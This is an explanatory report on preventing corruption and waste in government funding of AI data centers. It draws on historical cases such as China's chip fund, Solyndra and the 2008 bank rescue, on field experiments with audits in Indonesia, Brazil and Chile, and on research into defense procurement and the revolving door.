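China has much more experience than the US with buying shares in technology companies, and some of it is discouraging. In 2014 the Chinese government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to invest in chipmakers. The first round raised about 139 billion yuan (roughly $20 billion), and a second round in 2019 raised about 204 billion yuan. A company called Sino IC Capital managed the investments.

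In mid-2022 the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency announced investigations of the fund's head, Ding Wenwu, former Sino IC Capital head Lu Jun, and several of their colleagues. The agency gave little detail beyond its usual statement that it suspected serious violations of discipline and law. People under investigation by the party can rarely defend themselves in public, so the announcements are weak evidence of what any of these people did.

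Zhao Weiguo, one of the businesspeople whose companies the fund backed, ran Tsinghua Unigroup, a large chip group with state shareholders. In 2025 a Chinese court convicted him of corruption and gave him a suspended death sentence. State media reported that he had taken state assets worth about 470 million yuan ($65 million) and steered Unigroup's business to friends on terms that cost the state about 890 million yuan.

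If that account is right, government shareholding did not stop an executive from taking money out of the company through its suppliers. Executives at any state-backed AI data center could also buy from friends. An equity contract could require the company to disclose such purchases and let the government's auditors examine them.

It is hard to learn much more from the Chinese investigations because they followed some expensive failures, including Unigroup's 2020 bond default, and the party may have wanted to punish poor results as well as theft. Despite these failures, several of the companies the fund backed have grown a great deal, and in 2024 the government launched a third round of 344 billion yuan.

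### Solyndra's loan guarantee

In September 2009 the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a Californian company that made cylindrical solar panels. Prices for ordinary panels then fell sharply. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011. It had borrowed about $528 million of the loan, and the government recovered very little of that money.

The Department of Energy's inspector general investigated Solyndra for four years with the FBI. The inspector general concluded in a 2015 report that Solyndra officials had given the department inaccurate and misleading information, especially about sales contracts. The company presented these contracts as firm commitments when customers were already pressing for lower prices. The inspector general called the officials' conduct "at best, reckless and irresponsible" and at worst a deliberate deception, but prosecutors did not bring charges.

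The inspector general also criticized the Energy Department for missing signs that something was wrong. Its employees said they felt great pressure to process loan applications quickly. Republicans in Congress suspected political favoritism because a fundraiser for President Barack Obama had ties to Solyndra's largest investor. The fundraiser denied taking part in any talks with the government about the loan. The inspector general's case was about misleading statements and weak checks, not bribery.

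In early 2011, Solyndra was running out of cash. To rescue it, the department agreed that investors who put in another $75 million would get that money back before taxpayers did, which weakened the government's position. Officials hoped that a working factory would be worth more than a half-finished one. That may have been a sensible decision at the time, but rescues like this can create a soft budget constraint.

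A loan to an AI data center would have the same weak point, because repayment would depend on the tenant's promise to pay rent. Officials should get that promise and any side agreements directly from the tenant, rather than rely on the borrower's summary. They should also decide in advance who can approve a rescue.

A lending program that never lost money would probably be backing companies that didn't need help, so one failed loan doesn't show that a program is bad. By late 2014 the Energy Department had earned about $810 million in interest on its loans and lost about $780 million. This comparison makes the program look a little better than it was, because it leaves out what the government paid to borrow.

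### The 2008 bank rescue

The best evidence on how to oversee government shareholding comes from the financial crisis. In October 2008, Congress let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion on the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The government bought about $200 billion of preferred stock and warrants in 707 institutions, according to *The Shareholder President*, a law review article that criticizes the government's recent stake in Intel. In the wider rescue, the government also acquired 77.9% of the voting stock in the insurer AIG and 34% of Citigroup's.

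In the same law, Congress created a special inspector general to audit and investigate the program and a Congressional Oversight Panel that reported every 30 days. GAO had to monitor the spending, and the Treasury got the money in stages. However, the law left courts very little power to review the Treasury's decisions.

The special inspector general's clearest success was at Colonial Bank in Alabama. The Treasury had provisionally approved $553 million for Colonial if the bank could first raise $300 million from private investors. Lee Farkas, the chairman of a mortgage company that had been defrauding Colonial with help from insiders there, falsely claimed to have found investors for the $300 million. The special inspector general's office investigated the claim, and the Treasury never paid. A jury convicted Farkas in 2011. The safeguard worked because the government made its money conditional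 on private investment and investigators checked whether that investment was real.

By its own count, the office helped recover about $11 billion and send roughly 300 people to prison before it closed in 2024. These figures overstate what the office achieved alone, because it shared many of the cases with other agencies and some settlements had little to do with how a company got or used TARP money.

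The oversight panel's most useful work was on prices. In February 2009 it estimated that the Treasury had paid $254 billion for stock and warrants worth about $176 billion, a subsidy of $78 billion. The government still made money on the banks, recovering about $275 billion on $245 billion invested. Both results can be right because the Treasury took a risk for which private investors would have demanded a better price, and the risk paid off. A later profit on bank shares, or on Intel's, therefore doesn't prove that officials negotiated a good deal.

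The government also limited its own power as a shareholder. Most of its bank shares carried no ordinary voting rights, though the Treasury could appoint two directors if a bank missed six dividend payments. Where the government held common stock, it generally voted only on major matters such as mergers and the choice of directors. Independent trustees held the AIG stake. Officials promised that the holdings would be temporary, and the government had sold its shares in Citigroup, AIG and General Motors by the end of 2013.

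These limits probably helped to keep officials out of everyday business decisions, but they also had a drawback. In March 2009 AIG paid about $165 million in bonuses to employees of the division that had nearly destroyed it, and the government struggled to stop the payments despite owning most of the company. The limits also did not prevent informal pressure. That same month the Obama administration made General Motors' chief executive, Rick Wagoner, step down as a condition of further aid, when the government was only a lender to the company. Members of Congress also lobbied the carmakers to spare local dealers and warehouses.

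Voting limits don't affect how officials choose companies. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found in 2012 that banks with political connections were more likely to get TARP money than otherwise similar banks, and that the investments in connected banks performed worse. Connected banks might have known more about how to apply, which would explain why they were more likely to get money without favoritism, but wouldn't easily explain why the investments in them performed worse.

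The watchdogs had little power to make the Treasury follow their recommendations. Neil Barofsky, the first special inspector general, complained that it rejected some of his most important ones. For example, the Treasury resisted making banks report how they used the money, arguing that nobody could trace one dollar among many. When Barofsky's office wrote to more than 300 banks to ask, most could give at least a general account.

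A special inspector general for AI data centers could track one company's land, loans, tax relief and shares across several departments, which an inspector general inside a single department can't easily do. The special inspector general would need to start work before the government made the largest payments. The president could probably dismiss the inspector general, so a separate panel that reports to Congress would be a useful backup.

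### Why exposed cases can mislead

The delay before anyone noticed a problem varied a great deal from case to case.

| Case | What exposed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Odebrecht | A money-laundering investigation | More than ten years after the first known bribes |
| Indonesia's data centers | A cyberattack, which led prosecutors to the tenders | About five years after the first rigged tender |
| Windwave purchase (alleged) | A newspaper article | Four years after the sale |
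| China's chip fund (mostly allegations) | Party investigators, for reasons they haven't explained | Seven or eight years after the fund began |
| Solyndra | Bankruptcy | Two years after the guarantee |
| Colonial Bank | The special inspector general | Before the government paid |

Routine audits and complaints from losing bidders are missing from the middle column, but they may still be useful. An audit that stops a corrupt payment early usually produces a dull report that few people read, and when fear of auditors keeps an official from ever taking a bribe, there is no record at all. Famous cases are mostly ones in which the early checks failed, so they make safeguards look less effective than they are.

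Known cases can also exaggerate the connection between corruption and failure. Suppose 30 projects are corrupt, of which 10 fail and 20 work well. Investigators look hard at failures and expose 8 of the 10, but they find only 2 of the 20 that work. Eight of the ten known cases would then be failures, although most corrupt projects succeeded. The Indonesian case has this problem, because prosecutors might never have examined the tenders if hackers hadn't attacked.

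Conviction counts are even less useful for comparing countries, because they depend heavily on how independent prosecutors are. Politics can also affect them, as outsiders suspect in some Chinese cases.

The Odebrecht study partly avoids this problem. Because Odebrecht confessed to bribes on many projects at once, Campos and colleagues could include projects that nobody would otherwise have suspected, and compare them with others by the same builder. But a company that ran a secret bribery department for years may not have confessed to everything, and other builders may behave differently. To measure how common corruption is, investigators have to pick projects without waiting for a scandal.

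## What experiments show about audits and official discretion

Some researchers have measured corruption in ordinary projects that nobody had complained about, which is a fairer test of safeguards than studying famous scandals. Audits reduced theft in Indonesia and Brazil, but in Chile they also pushed officials away from open auctions. Giving officials more freedom to choose suppliers led to favoritism in Hungary, while some Italian studies found that results stayed the same or improved.

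### How researchers isolate cause

Comparing audited projects with unaudited ones can mislead, because auditors tend to visit projects that already look suspicious. The audited group could then have more theft even if every audit reduced it. Choosing by lottery which of 600 villages get an audit solves this problem, because the two groups should then be alike on average in honesty, wealth and everything else. A large difference in theft afterward probably comes from the audits.

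Governments rarely decide at random who must hold an auction, so researchers compare contracts just above and below legal thresholds. Suppose the law requires an open auction for contracts of €1 million or more. A €1,010,000 road repair is nearly the same job as a €990,000 one, but officials can choose the bidders for the cheaper one. If prices or winners change abruptly at €1 million, the rule is the likely cause.

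This method reveals little about contracts far from the threshold. It is also unreliable if officials can choose which side a contract falls on, for example by trimming a €1,010,000 estimate or splitting the job in two. Researchers check for this by looking for unusually many contracts just under the threshold.

### Missing gravel in Indonesia

The best-known experiment, reported in Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 villages in Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rocks and gravel. A village normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, in subdistricts that Olken picked at random, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present the results at a village meeting.

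Once construction ended, engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimeters square, in every road to estimate how much material it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about local prices and villagers about wages. Olken used this information to estimate what each road had actually cost, and counted the gap between that estimate and the village's reported spending as missing money. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so the team built four 60-meter test roads to see how much material normally disappears without theft.

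| What Olken changed | Missing share of road spending without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| A certain audit | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Invitations to public meetings | 25.2% | 23.0% |
| Invitations plus anonymous comment forms | 25.2% | 22.8% |

Audits cut missing spending by almost a third. The estimate is fairly imprecise. If audits had no effect, chance would still produce a gap this large about 6% of the time, and in one alternative analysis, the reduction was only 4.8 percentage points. The result is statistically stronger when it includes culverts and other small works. Each audit cost about $335 and prevented about $468 of theft, on projects that cost $8,875 on average. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, so the threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the reduction.

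Olken's team sent out 300 or 500 invitations to each public meeting where project officials had to account for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending barely changed. The invitations cut missing wages from 37% to 18%, probably because workers came to claim their own pay. Nobody had a similar personal reason to check how much rock was used. Comment forms helped only when schools handed them out. Neighborhood heads, who distributed the rest, seem to have favored villagers who already liked the project.

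Public participation may work better than the table suggests. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista reanalyzed Olken's experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that participation substantially reduced missing spending in villages without an audit, but had no effect in villages with one. Villagers may have left monitoring to the auditors. Almost half of the villages were certain to be audited, which would have lowered the average effect of participation.

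Even when an audit was certain, 19% of the money went missing. The auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were usually missing receipts or unwritten bids, which look suspicious but don't prove theft. Officials also adapted by giving jobs to relatives, since the auditors didn't check who was hired. Relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road in audited villages than in others.

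### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil has run a similar test on much larger budgets. Since 2003, its federal comptroller has chosen towns by public lottery and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each for a week or two to check how it spent federal money. The comptroller publishes the reports online and sends them to prosecutors and the police. By early 2015, it had audited 1,949 towns, some more than once.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2017), in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, compared towns being audited again with towns from the same lottery being audited for the first time. The previously audited towns had about 8% fewer acts of corruption, such as fake receipts or payments for unfinished buildings, but about as much mismanagement, such as badly stored medicine.

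Each additional audited neighbor also reduced a town's corruption by 7.5% if the town had a local AM radio station, but had no clear effect in towns without local media. Some towns in the comparison group had heard about nearby audits, so the 8% figure probably understates the full effect.

Mayors seem to have feared prosecutors more than voters. An audit raised the chance of a later police crackdown or a mayor's conviction by 20%. The researchers estimate that these legal risks account for 72% of the fall in corruption, but that share depends on their model's assumptions, so it is less certain than the 8% estimate.

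The researchers estimate that an earlier audit saved about 355,000 reais a year per town, but this assumes that 8% fewer corrupt acts means 8% less stolen money. Officials could have committed fewer but larger frauds, and a count of irregularities would not show the change in size.

Brazil's effect looks much smaller than Indonesia's, but the two studies measured different things. Olken told officials that an audit was certain, whereas Brazilian mayors only knew from experience that they might be audited again. In a separate Brazilian experiment that Avis and colleagues describe, the comptroller warned 120 towns that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The share of purchases with waste or corruption fell by about 20%. The results from both countries fit the basic theory of deterrence, in which officials respond to the chance of getting caught.

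### How audits discouraged auctions in Chile

Chile's comptroller gave each public body a secret score for its size and importance, and was more likely to audit those above certain cutoffs. *Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2023) compares very similar bodies just above and just below these cutoffs in 2011 and 2012. Those just above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited.

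The bodies just above a cutoff then spent 7 to 9 percentage points less of their money through open auctions, and most of the difference went to direct contracts with suppliers they chose. This surprised the comptroller's leaders, since the government had been promoting auctions. More than half of the increase in direct contracts came from purchases that officials justified as emergencies, an excuse that is hard to disprove later. New, large and out-of-region suppliers won fewer contracts. Prices rose by about 10 to 15% for some standardized products, though the researchers could compare prices for only a small part of total spending.

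To find out why, the comptroller ran extra audits of 105 contracts and recorded every check. Auditors made about 51 checks on an average auction and 19 on a direct contract. They also found more than twice as many violations in the auctions, because an auction has more steps where an officer can make a mistake. In a survey of 213 purchasing officers, 73% said the consequences of such a violation were at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. An honest officer could therefore avoid trouble by not holding auctions.

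The effect was about half as large a year later, and the study covers medium-risk bodies in a country with little corruption. Still, the same mechanism could operate anywhere that auditors follow a checklist and officials can choose between a long procedure and a short one. Officials in Java had no simpler way to buy gravel, so they could not respond to the audits as Chilean officials did.

Auditors should still check both auctions and direct contracts. They could check a random sample of the steps in an auction and spend the time they save on the reasons officials gave for not holding one. Chile's comptroller has since increased its audits of bodies that rely heavily on direct contracts. US auditors following the same approach would examine the written justification for a sole-source award before the paperwork for a competitive one.

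### More freedom to choose suppliers

*Below the radar*, an investigative report by Atlatszo, describes a change in Hungarian law that let public bodies invite specific suppliers instead of holding an open auction for contracts below a certain expected value. It reports that well-informed suppliers earned about €20 million from contracts just under the limit.

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, found many more contracts just below the value above which auctions were required than just above it. Officials were evidently setting contract values to avoid auctions, so a simple comparison of contracts on either side of the threshold would be misleading. Szucs therefore also used the timing of the reform and an economic model to estimate the effects of the extra discretion. It raised prices, led officials to choose less productive contractors and benefited politically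 connected firms.

Italian public works have a similar threshold, below which officials can choose whom to invite to bid. *The effect of discretion on procurement performance* (Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo, 2018) found that the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly when officials had this freedom, but the contracts' results were no worse and may have been better. This remained true after the researchers accounted for regional corruption and court efficiency.

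*Rules, discretion, and corruption in procurement* (2025), another Italian study, used confidential records of firms and officials under investigation for corruption. Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues found that negotiated awards were linked to corruption only when officials had also limited competition. In an earlier version, Decarolis and colleagues specified the warning sign as inviting fewer bidders than the rules required. In another version, they estimated that a large increase in discretion during the 2000s produced only a minimal increase in contracts won by firms under investigation.

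But more discretion has had worse results elsewhere in Italy. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2018) examines a reform that gave officials more freedom over municipal works between 2009 and 2013. Firms with a local politician among their managers or shareholders won a larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive on average.

### Why the studies disagree

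The studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A firm may keep winning contracts because it has ties to the official or because it does good work. Coviello and colleagues looked at how contracts turned out, which helps to separate these explanations. Studies that look mainly at who won can't separate them as well, though an official choosing for quality would probably not pick less productive firms.

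How much competition remains also matters. An official who must invite several qualified firms can exclude a builder with a bad record without handing the job to a friend. There is much more room for abuse if the official can invite one favored firm and two weak ones. This could explain why Decarolis and colleagues found corruption mainly where competition was limited, and why Hungary's looser procedure did badly.

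Italy may also give discretion mostly to officials who are less likely to abuse it. Decarolis and colleagues think a central monitor limits discretion for the types of purchases and places with the most corruption. If so, the good average results come partly from that monitoring, and giving every office the same freedom could lead to much more corruption. They still conclude that Italy uses discretion too little, since the potential gains are large and the added corruption is modest. That conclusion is reasonable for the contracts they studied, but their records would miss any firm that bribed officials without being investigated.

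Manipulation of contract values could bias the Italian comparisons too. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found that many Italian public bodies set contract values just below the thresholds, and that these bodies had appointed rather than elected leaders. A simple comparison will make discretion look better than it is if unusually capable officials trim contracts to avoid red tape, and worse if corrupt officials do most of the trimming.

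Czech evidence suggests that outside supervision also limits the harm from favoritism. *The Cost of Favoritism in Public Procurement* reports that favoring politically connected Czech firms raised contract prices by 6% of the estimated cost without improving quality. The harm was smaller where a higher level of government also oversaw the purchase.

Discretion seems safest when officials must still consider several real competitors and someone outside their office checks the result. Hungary's experience is a good argument against removing both the auction and the competition, but the better Italian results suggest that officials shouldn't have to hold an open auction for every small repair.

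### Waste without bribes

Governments can overpay a lot even when nobody is corrupt. *Active and Passive Waste in Government Spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) found that some Italian public bodies consistently paid more than others for equivalent standardized goods. The paper calls waste "active" if it benefits the official, as a bribe does, and "passive" if it doesn't, as with red tape or incompetence.

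They could separate the two because Italy had a national purchasing agency that offered many of the same goods. Suppose two hospitals each pay €130 for a chair that the agency sells for €100. At the first, the manager is bad at finding suppliers, so buying from the agency makes the job easier. At the second, the manager gets €10 from the supplier for every chair and would lose that money by switching. If the bodies that overpay most are the most eager to use the agency, most of the waste is probably passive.

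Avis and colleagues, in their summary of the study, report that more than 80% of the waste was passive. One weakness of the method is that a corrupt manager might buy chairs through the agency to look honest while taking bribes on building work. The result also covers only ordinary goods in one country. In Brazil, 74% of the irregularities auditors found involved corruption, though that is a share of incidents, not money.

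If most waste is passive, catching dishonest officials will not prevent most of it. Training, price comparisons and simpler procedures may save more money. This supports part of the US government's case for shortening its purchasing rules. However, comparing prices requires a record of what each agency bought and why, so governments should be more careful about cutting record-keeping requirements than other procedural steps.

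### Do the results apply to one huge project?

These studies cover small purchases, and their estimates cannot be used to predict how much an audit would save on an AI data center. A $44 billion data center costs as much as about five million of the roads in Olken's study. Chile's data exclude large public works such as airports and highways, and the threshold studies describe only contracts near the threshold.

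A single project also can't provide a comparison group, so if one audited data center came in under budget, nobody could tell whether the audit was the reason. In Java, the standard deviation of the missing share across villages was 34 percentage points, four times the effect of the audits. Olken could detect that effect only by averaging over hundreds of roads.

Some findings probably carry over. Audits should be easier to justify on a huge project, because their cost doesn't have to grow in proportion to the budget. A $44 million audit of a $44 billion data center would pay for itself if it cut losses by 0.1% of the budget. Olken's audits cut losses by about 8.5% of project budgets. But a company with billions of dollars at stake can afford much better accountants than a village can, and could offer an auditor a very large bribe or a well-paid job. Rotating auditors and having a second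 team repeat some of the work would reduce that risk.

Auditors of a data center, however, should probably focus on financial terms rather than quantities. Nearly all the missing money in Java came from overstated quantities, because the price of gravel was easy to find out but the amount under the road was hard to check. In a data center, inspectors can count the racks of chips. The rent, the terms of a guarantee and the price of the government's shares are much harder to judge, so favoritism is more likely there.

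Officials may also avoid strict rules as officials did in Hungary and Chile. They can't make a $44 billion project look like a small purchase, but they may be able to structure it as a lease, a share purchase or an "other transaction" agreement, all of which face fewer competition rules. Officials can have good reasons for choosing one of these forms. Requiring them to explain their choice in writing, and having auditors check the explanation, would make it harder to choose a form just to avoid the stricter rules.

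The case for discretion is weaker for a project with only three or four possible builders. An Italian town can punish a bad contractor by inviting someone else next year, but a government with so few choices can't easily do that. But a shortage of bidders is also a weaker sign of corruption for a data center than for an Italian road, since officials may have had no other companies to invite.

Public meetings could help with some parts of a project. Olken's results suggest that residents will watch what affects them directly, such as water use, noise and electricity bills. They have little reason to spend months studying whether the federal government got a fair price for its land, so professional auditors would have to do that. Meetings would also need to be open to everyone, not just to people chosen by the developer or the mayor.

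A large project could still produce some evidence of its own. Suppose a builder will make 1,000 requests for extra payment. The government could randomly select 500 for a full engineering review and tell the builder before each request whether it will be reviewed. Independent engineers could later estimate the fair cost of a sample from both groups. If the builder overcharged by 9% without a review and 4% with one, the government would have a good estimate of how much reviews reduce overcharging on that project. It could not use this method to test how it chose the builder, because it makes that decision only once.

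## What defense procurement data show about competition and the revolving door

Defense purchasing resembles the market for AI data centers in that only a few companies can do the work, officials can cite urgent threats from rival countries, and secrecy hides many details from the public. Researchers also have many defense contracts to study, since the Defense Department awards about $500 billion worth a year, more than half of all federal purchasing, according to *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies* (Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker, 2026).

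Weapons makers often compete to develop a new system, but then one of them builds it and faces no rival for years. A government that relies on a single AI campus could also end up with a supplier that has no rival. Weapons makers and AI companies also depend heavily on one government's decisions. Companies rarely build a fighter jet without the Pentagon as a customer, and an AI company can get federal land or an export license only from the federal government.

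AI and cloud companies differ from defense contractors mainly in having huge private markets. Officials can therefore compare an offer with what private customers pay. But they also have less leverage, because losing future government work would hurt Amazon much less than Lockheed Martin.

### What happened when officials advertised contracts

Federal agencies generally must advertise a contract on a government website if they expect it to cost more than $25,000. Carril and colleagues used that threshold to study about 86,000 competitive defense contracts worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Some officials seem to have kept contracts just under $25,000 to avoid advertising, but correcting for this barely changed the results.

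Advertising raised the number of bids by about 60% and cut prices by an average of 6%, but it made cost overruns 7% more likely and delays 8% more likely.

The new bidders caused most of the overruns. When officials don't advertise, they can invite companies they know and leave out those that did bad work before. Advertising attracts companies they don't know, and officials buying at this scale nearly always have to take the lowest acceptable price. The lower price was worth the extra risk for simple products, but for complex ones the overruns cost more than the government saved. Carril and colleagues estimate that advertising nearly all the simple purchases and few of the complex ones would cut costs by 1.5%, or $104 million a year.

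Even for a purchase as complex as an AI data center, this result is a poor argument for negotiating privately with one trusted company. The harm came from combining open bidding with a rule that the cheapest bidder wins, and agencies don't have to follow that rule for large contracts. They can advertise a data center widely and still reject a bidder with a poor record or a weak technical plan. They also need the information from rival bids much more than someone buying $25,000 of office equipment does.

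### Why technology purchases attract few bids

Advertising a contract doesn't guarantee much competition. Kang and Miller (2022) studied federal contracts for information technology and telecommunications in *Winning by Default*. About 45% of the contracts had only one bid, according to Kang (Carnegie Mellon University, *Why Do Almost Half of Government Contracts Have No Competition?*). Even when any company could compete, the median was two bids (Federal News Network, *Researchers at CMU say federal procurement could be more competitive*).

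One explanation is that a skilled official can negotiate a lower price without finding another bidder. Sellers' costs also tend to be similar. If every company could do a job for between $9.8 million and $10 million, a second bidder would reduce the cost by at most $200,000, and finding one takes time. A single bid is therefore weak evidence of corruption.

Kang and Miller found that agencies would look for more bidders if sellers' costs varied more. Analysts' cost estimates for a one-gigawatt AI data center differ by up to $25 billion. If real offers differed by a tenth of that, finding another bidder could save $2.5 billion. Low competition may be sensible for a small software purchase but very expensive for an AI campus.

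### Audits of flexible defense agreements

The Defense Department increasingly relies on "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most purchasing rules. In March 2025 the defense secretary ordered officials to favor them over other types of contract when buying technology, according to GovWin IQ's *Trends in Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority, FY 2023-2025* (2026). Spending on them nevertheless stayed steady.

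Defense officials told GAO that other transaction agreements can attract companies that have never worked with the military, because the two sides can set their own terms. But they also said the government has less oversight of contractors' costs than under a standard contract, and many of the officials switch to a standard contract for production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Defense Department doesn't track critical information that could show whether the agreements work as intended.

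The gaps are basic. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that the department track how much money went to each consortium, a group of companies through which it places some of these agreements. The department agreed but had only partly carried out the recommendation. An agency planning to use these agreements for an AI data center should record the number of offers and the final cost. Otherwise, it will be hard to tell later whether the flexibility helped taxpayers or just the company.

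### Operation Ill Wind and Darleen Druyun

Secrecy makes inside information valuable to bidders. In 1986 a consultant offered to sell a Virginia defense contractor information about its competitors' bids. The contractor told the authorities, which led to Operation Ill Wind, an investigation by the FBI and the Navy. Prosecutors brought cases against more than 60 companies, consultants and officials. Melvyn Paisley, who had moved from Boeing to a senior post in the Navy, pleaded guilty to bribery and other crimes.

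Congress passed the Procurement Integrity Act in 1988, while the investigation was still under way. The act limited leaks and job talks, but Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, later discussed a job at Boeing while negotiating with the company over refueling tankers.

The Air Force planned to lease the tankers in a $23.5 billion deal. According to *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012), Druyun gave Boeing an inflated price and shared confidential information about a competitor. Boeing had also hired her daughter and her daughter's fiancé at her request. She joined Boeing herself in early 2003, and the company fired her that November, along with the executive who had recruited her. Druyun pleaded guilty to a felony and got nine months in prison, and the executive got four.

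Congress blocked the lease in 2004. Structuring the deal as a lease had helped make it look affordable, because the Air Force would have spread the cost over many years instead of requesting the full price of the planes upfront.

Prosecutors could prove this case because Druyun and Boeing had discussed a specific job during a specific negotiation. The case would have been much harder to prove if, as in De Chiara and Schwarz's model, Druyun had simply been generous to Boeing for years and then accepted an offer after leaving the government.

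### What former officials may do

Section 207 of the federal criminal code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, is the main criminal law on what officials may do after leaving government. For former executive branch officials, it mainly bans contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence a decision.

| Former official | Banned contact | Length |
|---|---|---|
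| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on a specific matter, such as a contract | Any federal agency or court, about that matter | Life |
| Anyone responsible for a specific matter in their last year | Any federal agency or court, about that matter | Two years |
| Senior officials | Their old department, about any matter | One year |
| Top officials, such as cabinet secretaries | Their old department and senior appointees elsewhere, about any matter | Two years |

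The one-year ban on senior officials doesn't apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year.

These restrictions don't stop anyone from taking a job, as the government's ethics office explains in *18 U.S.C. § 207*. They also allow a lot of work behind the scenes. An official who negotiated a data center lease could join the developer soon afterward and coach its staff through a renegotiation, as long as the official didn't contact the government about the lease or reveal confidential information.

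Some defense and procurement officials face stricter rules. GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) describes a law that bars former generals, admirals and senior Defense Department civilians from some lobbying, including behind-the-scenes work, for one or two years. The Procurement Integrity Act also bars some officials who handle a contract above $10 million from taking pay from the contractor for a year afterward. But an official who approves a lease or a share purchase often faces neither restriction, even if the deal is worth far more than $10 million.

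Enforcement is hard to judge because the Defense Department's inspector general doesn't count alleged or confirmed violations. Defense ethics officials told GAO that most large contractors take the rules seriously, and GAO found only a handful of reported violations by former defense personnel in a decade, but the true number could be higher.

### How many officials move to contractors

GAO matched personnel records with tax data to find former Defense Department officials at 14 major defense contractors. In 2019 these companies employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials who had left the department since 2014. About 94% of them were acquisition officials, who manage programs and contracts.

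That was less than 2% of the roughly 100,000 such officials who left over those six years. But the count excludes those who worked for other contractors or for consulting firms that contractors hired.

Nine weapons developers employed about 96% of the 1,718 former officials. The other five contractors, which mainly sell commercial products and services, employed very few. This suggests that knowing the Pentagon is much more useful to a company that depends on it. An AI company with mostly private customers may have little reason to hire former procurement officials, but would have more reason to hire people from the departments that control its land, power or export licenses.

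An older GAO survey found 2,435 such officials at 52 contractors in 2006, according to *Brass Parachutes*, a report by the watchdog group POGO. The two totals can't show a trend because they cover different numbers of companies. The earlier survey also found that at least 422 people could have been working on contracts that their former agency, office or command was responsible for, and those moves are the most worth checking.

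Contractors don't have a full list of the former defense officials they employ. Ten of them reported 816 to GAO, which found 1,149 at the same companies. Some said their personnel systems weren't designed to identify former defense employees. To find out who has moved to the companies it supports, the government will probably have to use its own records.

### What investors think a connection is worth

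Luechinger and Moser used share prices to measure the value of these moves. They studied people whom presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama nominated to Senate-confirmed defense posts. They compared the change in connected companies' share prices on the day of the news with the change expected from the wider market's movement.

When a president picked someone from a company for a defense post, the company's shares gained an extra 0.82% in one day on average. For a company worth $50 billion, that would be about $410 million. When a company hired a former defense appointee, the average gain was 0.79%, though the statistical evidence was weaker. Repeating the test with placebo events showed no such effect.

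Expertise could easily explain why a company becomes more valuable when it hires a former official. The gain when one of its own people leaves for the government is harder to explain. These gains were larger for top government posts, which suggests that investors cared about the new job and weren't just glad to see a bad executive go. The gains also remained after adjusting for the rest of the industry, so investors weren't just expecting higher defense spending.

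Even so, investors may have expected officials to choose a former employer's products out of honest preference rather than favoritism, since someone who spent ten years at a company knows its products well. Share prices also reflect investors' beliefs, which can be wrong. The sample has only 85 connections in each direction, and Luechinger and Moser cite an earlier study that found no share-price reaction to news about Vice President Dick Cheney at companies with ties to him.

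The rise in a company's share price when an appointment is announced may understate the gain, because investors often expect the appointment beforehand. *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door* (Koch, Luechinger and Moser, 2024) corrects for this using betting odds on cabinet nominations in the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. Shares in companies connected to the nominees rose strongly, while shares in companies connected to the runners-up fell modestly.

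### Expertise or favors

Supporters of the revolving door argue that it spreads knowledge. Former officials can explain to a company what the government needs, and GAO says the Defense Department benefits from better communication with contractors that employ them. Likewise, a department that has never hired from the AI industry may struggle to tell a good data center proposal from a bad one.

In *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, Emery and Faccio (2025) tested this view against the suspicion that companies hire officials to repay favors. They examined the careers of 420,153 people in top jobs at 12,869 companies. More than half of the companies had at least one former federal agency employee in such a job.

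After a company hired someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year rose by 74 to 87%. A 10% chance, for example, would have risen to between 17 and 19%. Hiring someone who had left longer ago had no such effect, presumably because that person's knowledge and contacts were out of date.

Contracts also became more common in the year before an official joined a company, as they would if officials were trading contracts for jobs. But this pattern wasn't linked to the most powerful officials, who could help a company most, and some companies may have hired the official to help carry out a contract they had just won. Emery and Faccio therefore think officials' knowledge is the main explanation.

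The results on renegotiation are less comforting. Companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate contracts after hiring a former official, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. The effect was concentrated in simpler contracts, so the companies weren't just hiring experts for difficult projects that were bound to change. Former officials' knowledge seems to include how to get more money from their old agency.

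Studies disagree about whether officials who move to industry were lenient towards it beforehand, according to Emery and Faccio's review. Patent examiners who granted a company more patents were more likely to get a job there. But several studies of telecommunications and financial regulators found that tougher regulators were more likely to move to industry, perhaps because toughness shows skill and a company hiring a lawyer or an engineer may want someone who knows where the problems are.

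Any large price increase that a company gets from an agency within two years of hiring one of the agency's officials would automatically go to outside review. This would be a more targeted safeguard than a long ban on such jobs. The company could still use the official's expertise, but it would have to convince someone who isn't the official's former colleague that the increase is justified.

### Political connections and contract changes

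Companies can get similar help from politicians without hiring anyone. *Political Influence and the Renegotiation of Government Contracts* (Brogaard, Denes and colleagues, 2021) found that politically connected companies bid low, then successfully renegotiated the price, deadlines and incentives. The results hold across industries and contract types, so they aren't specific to defense.

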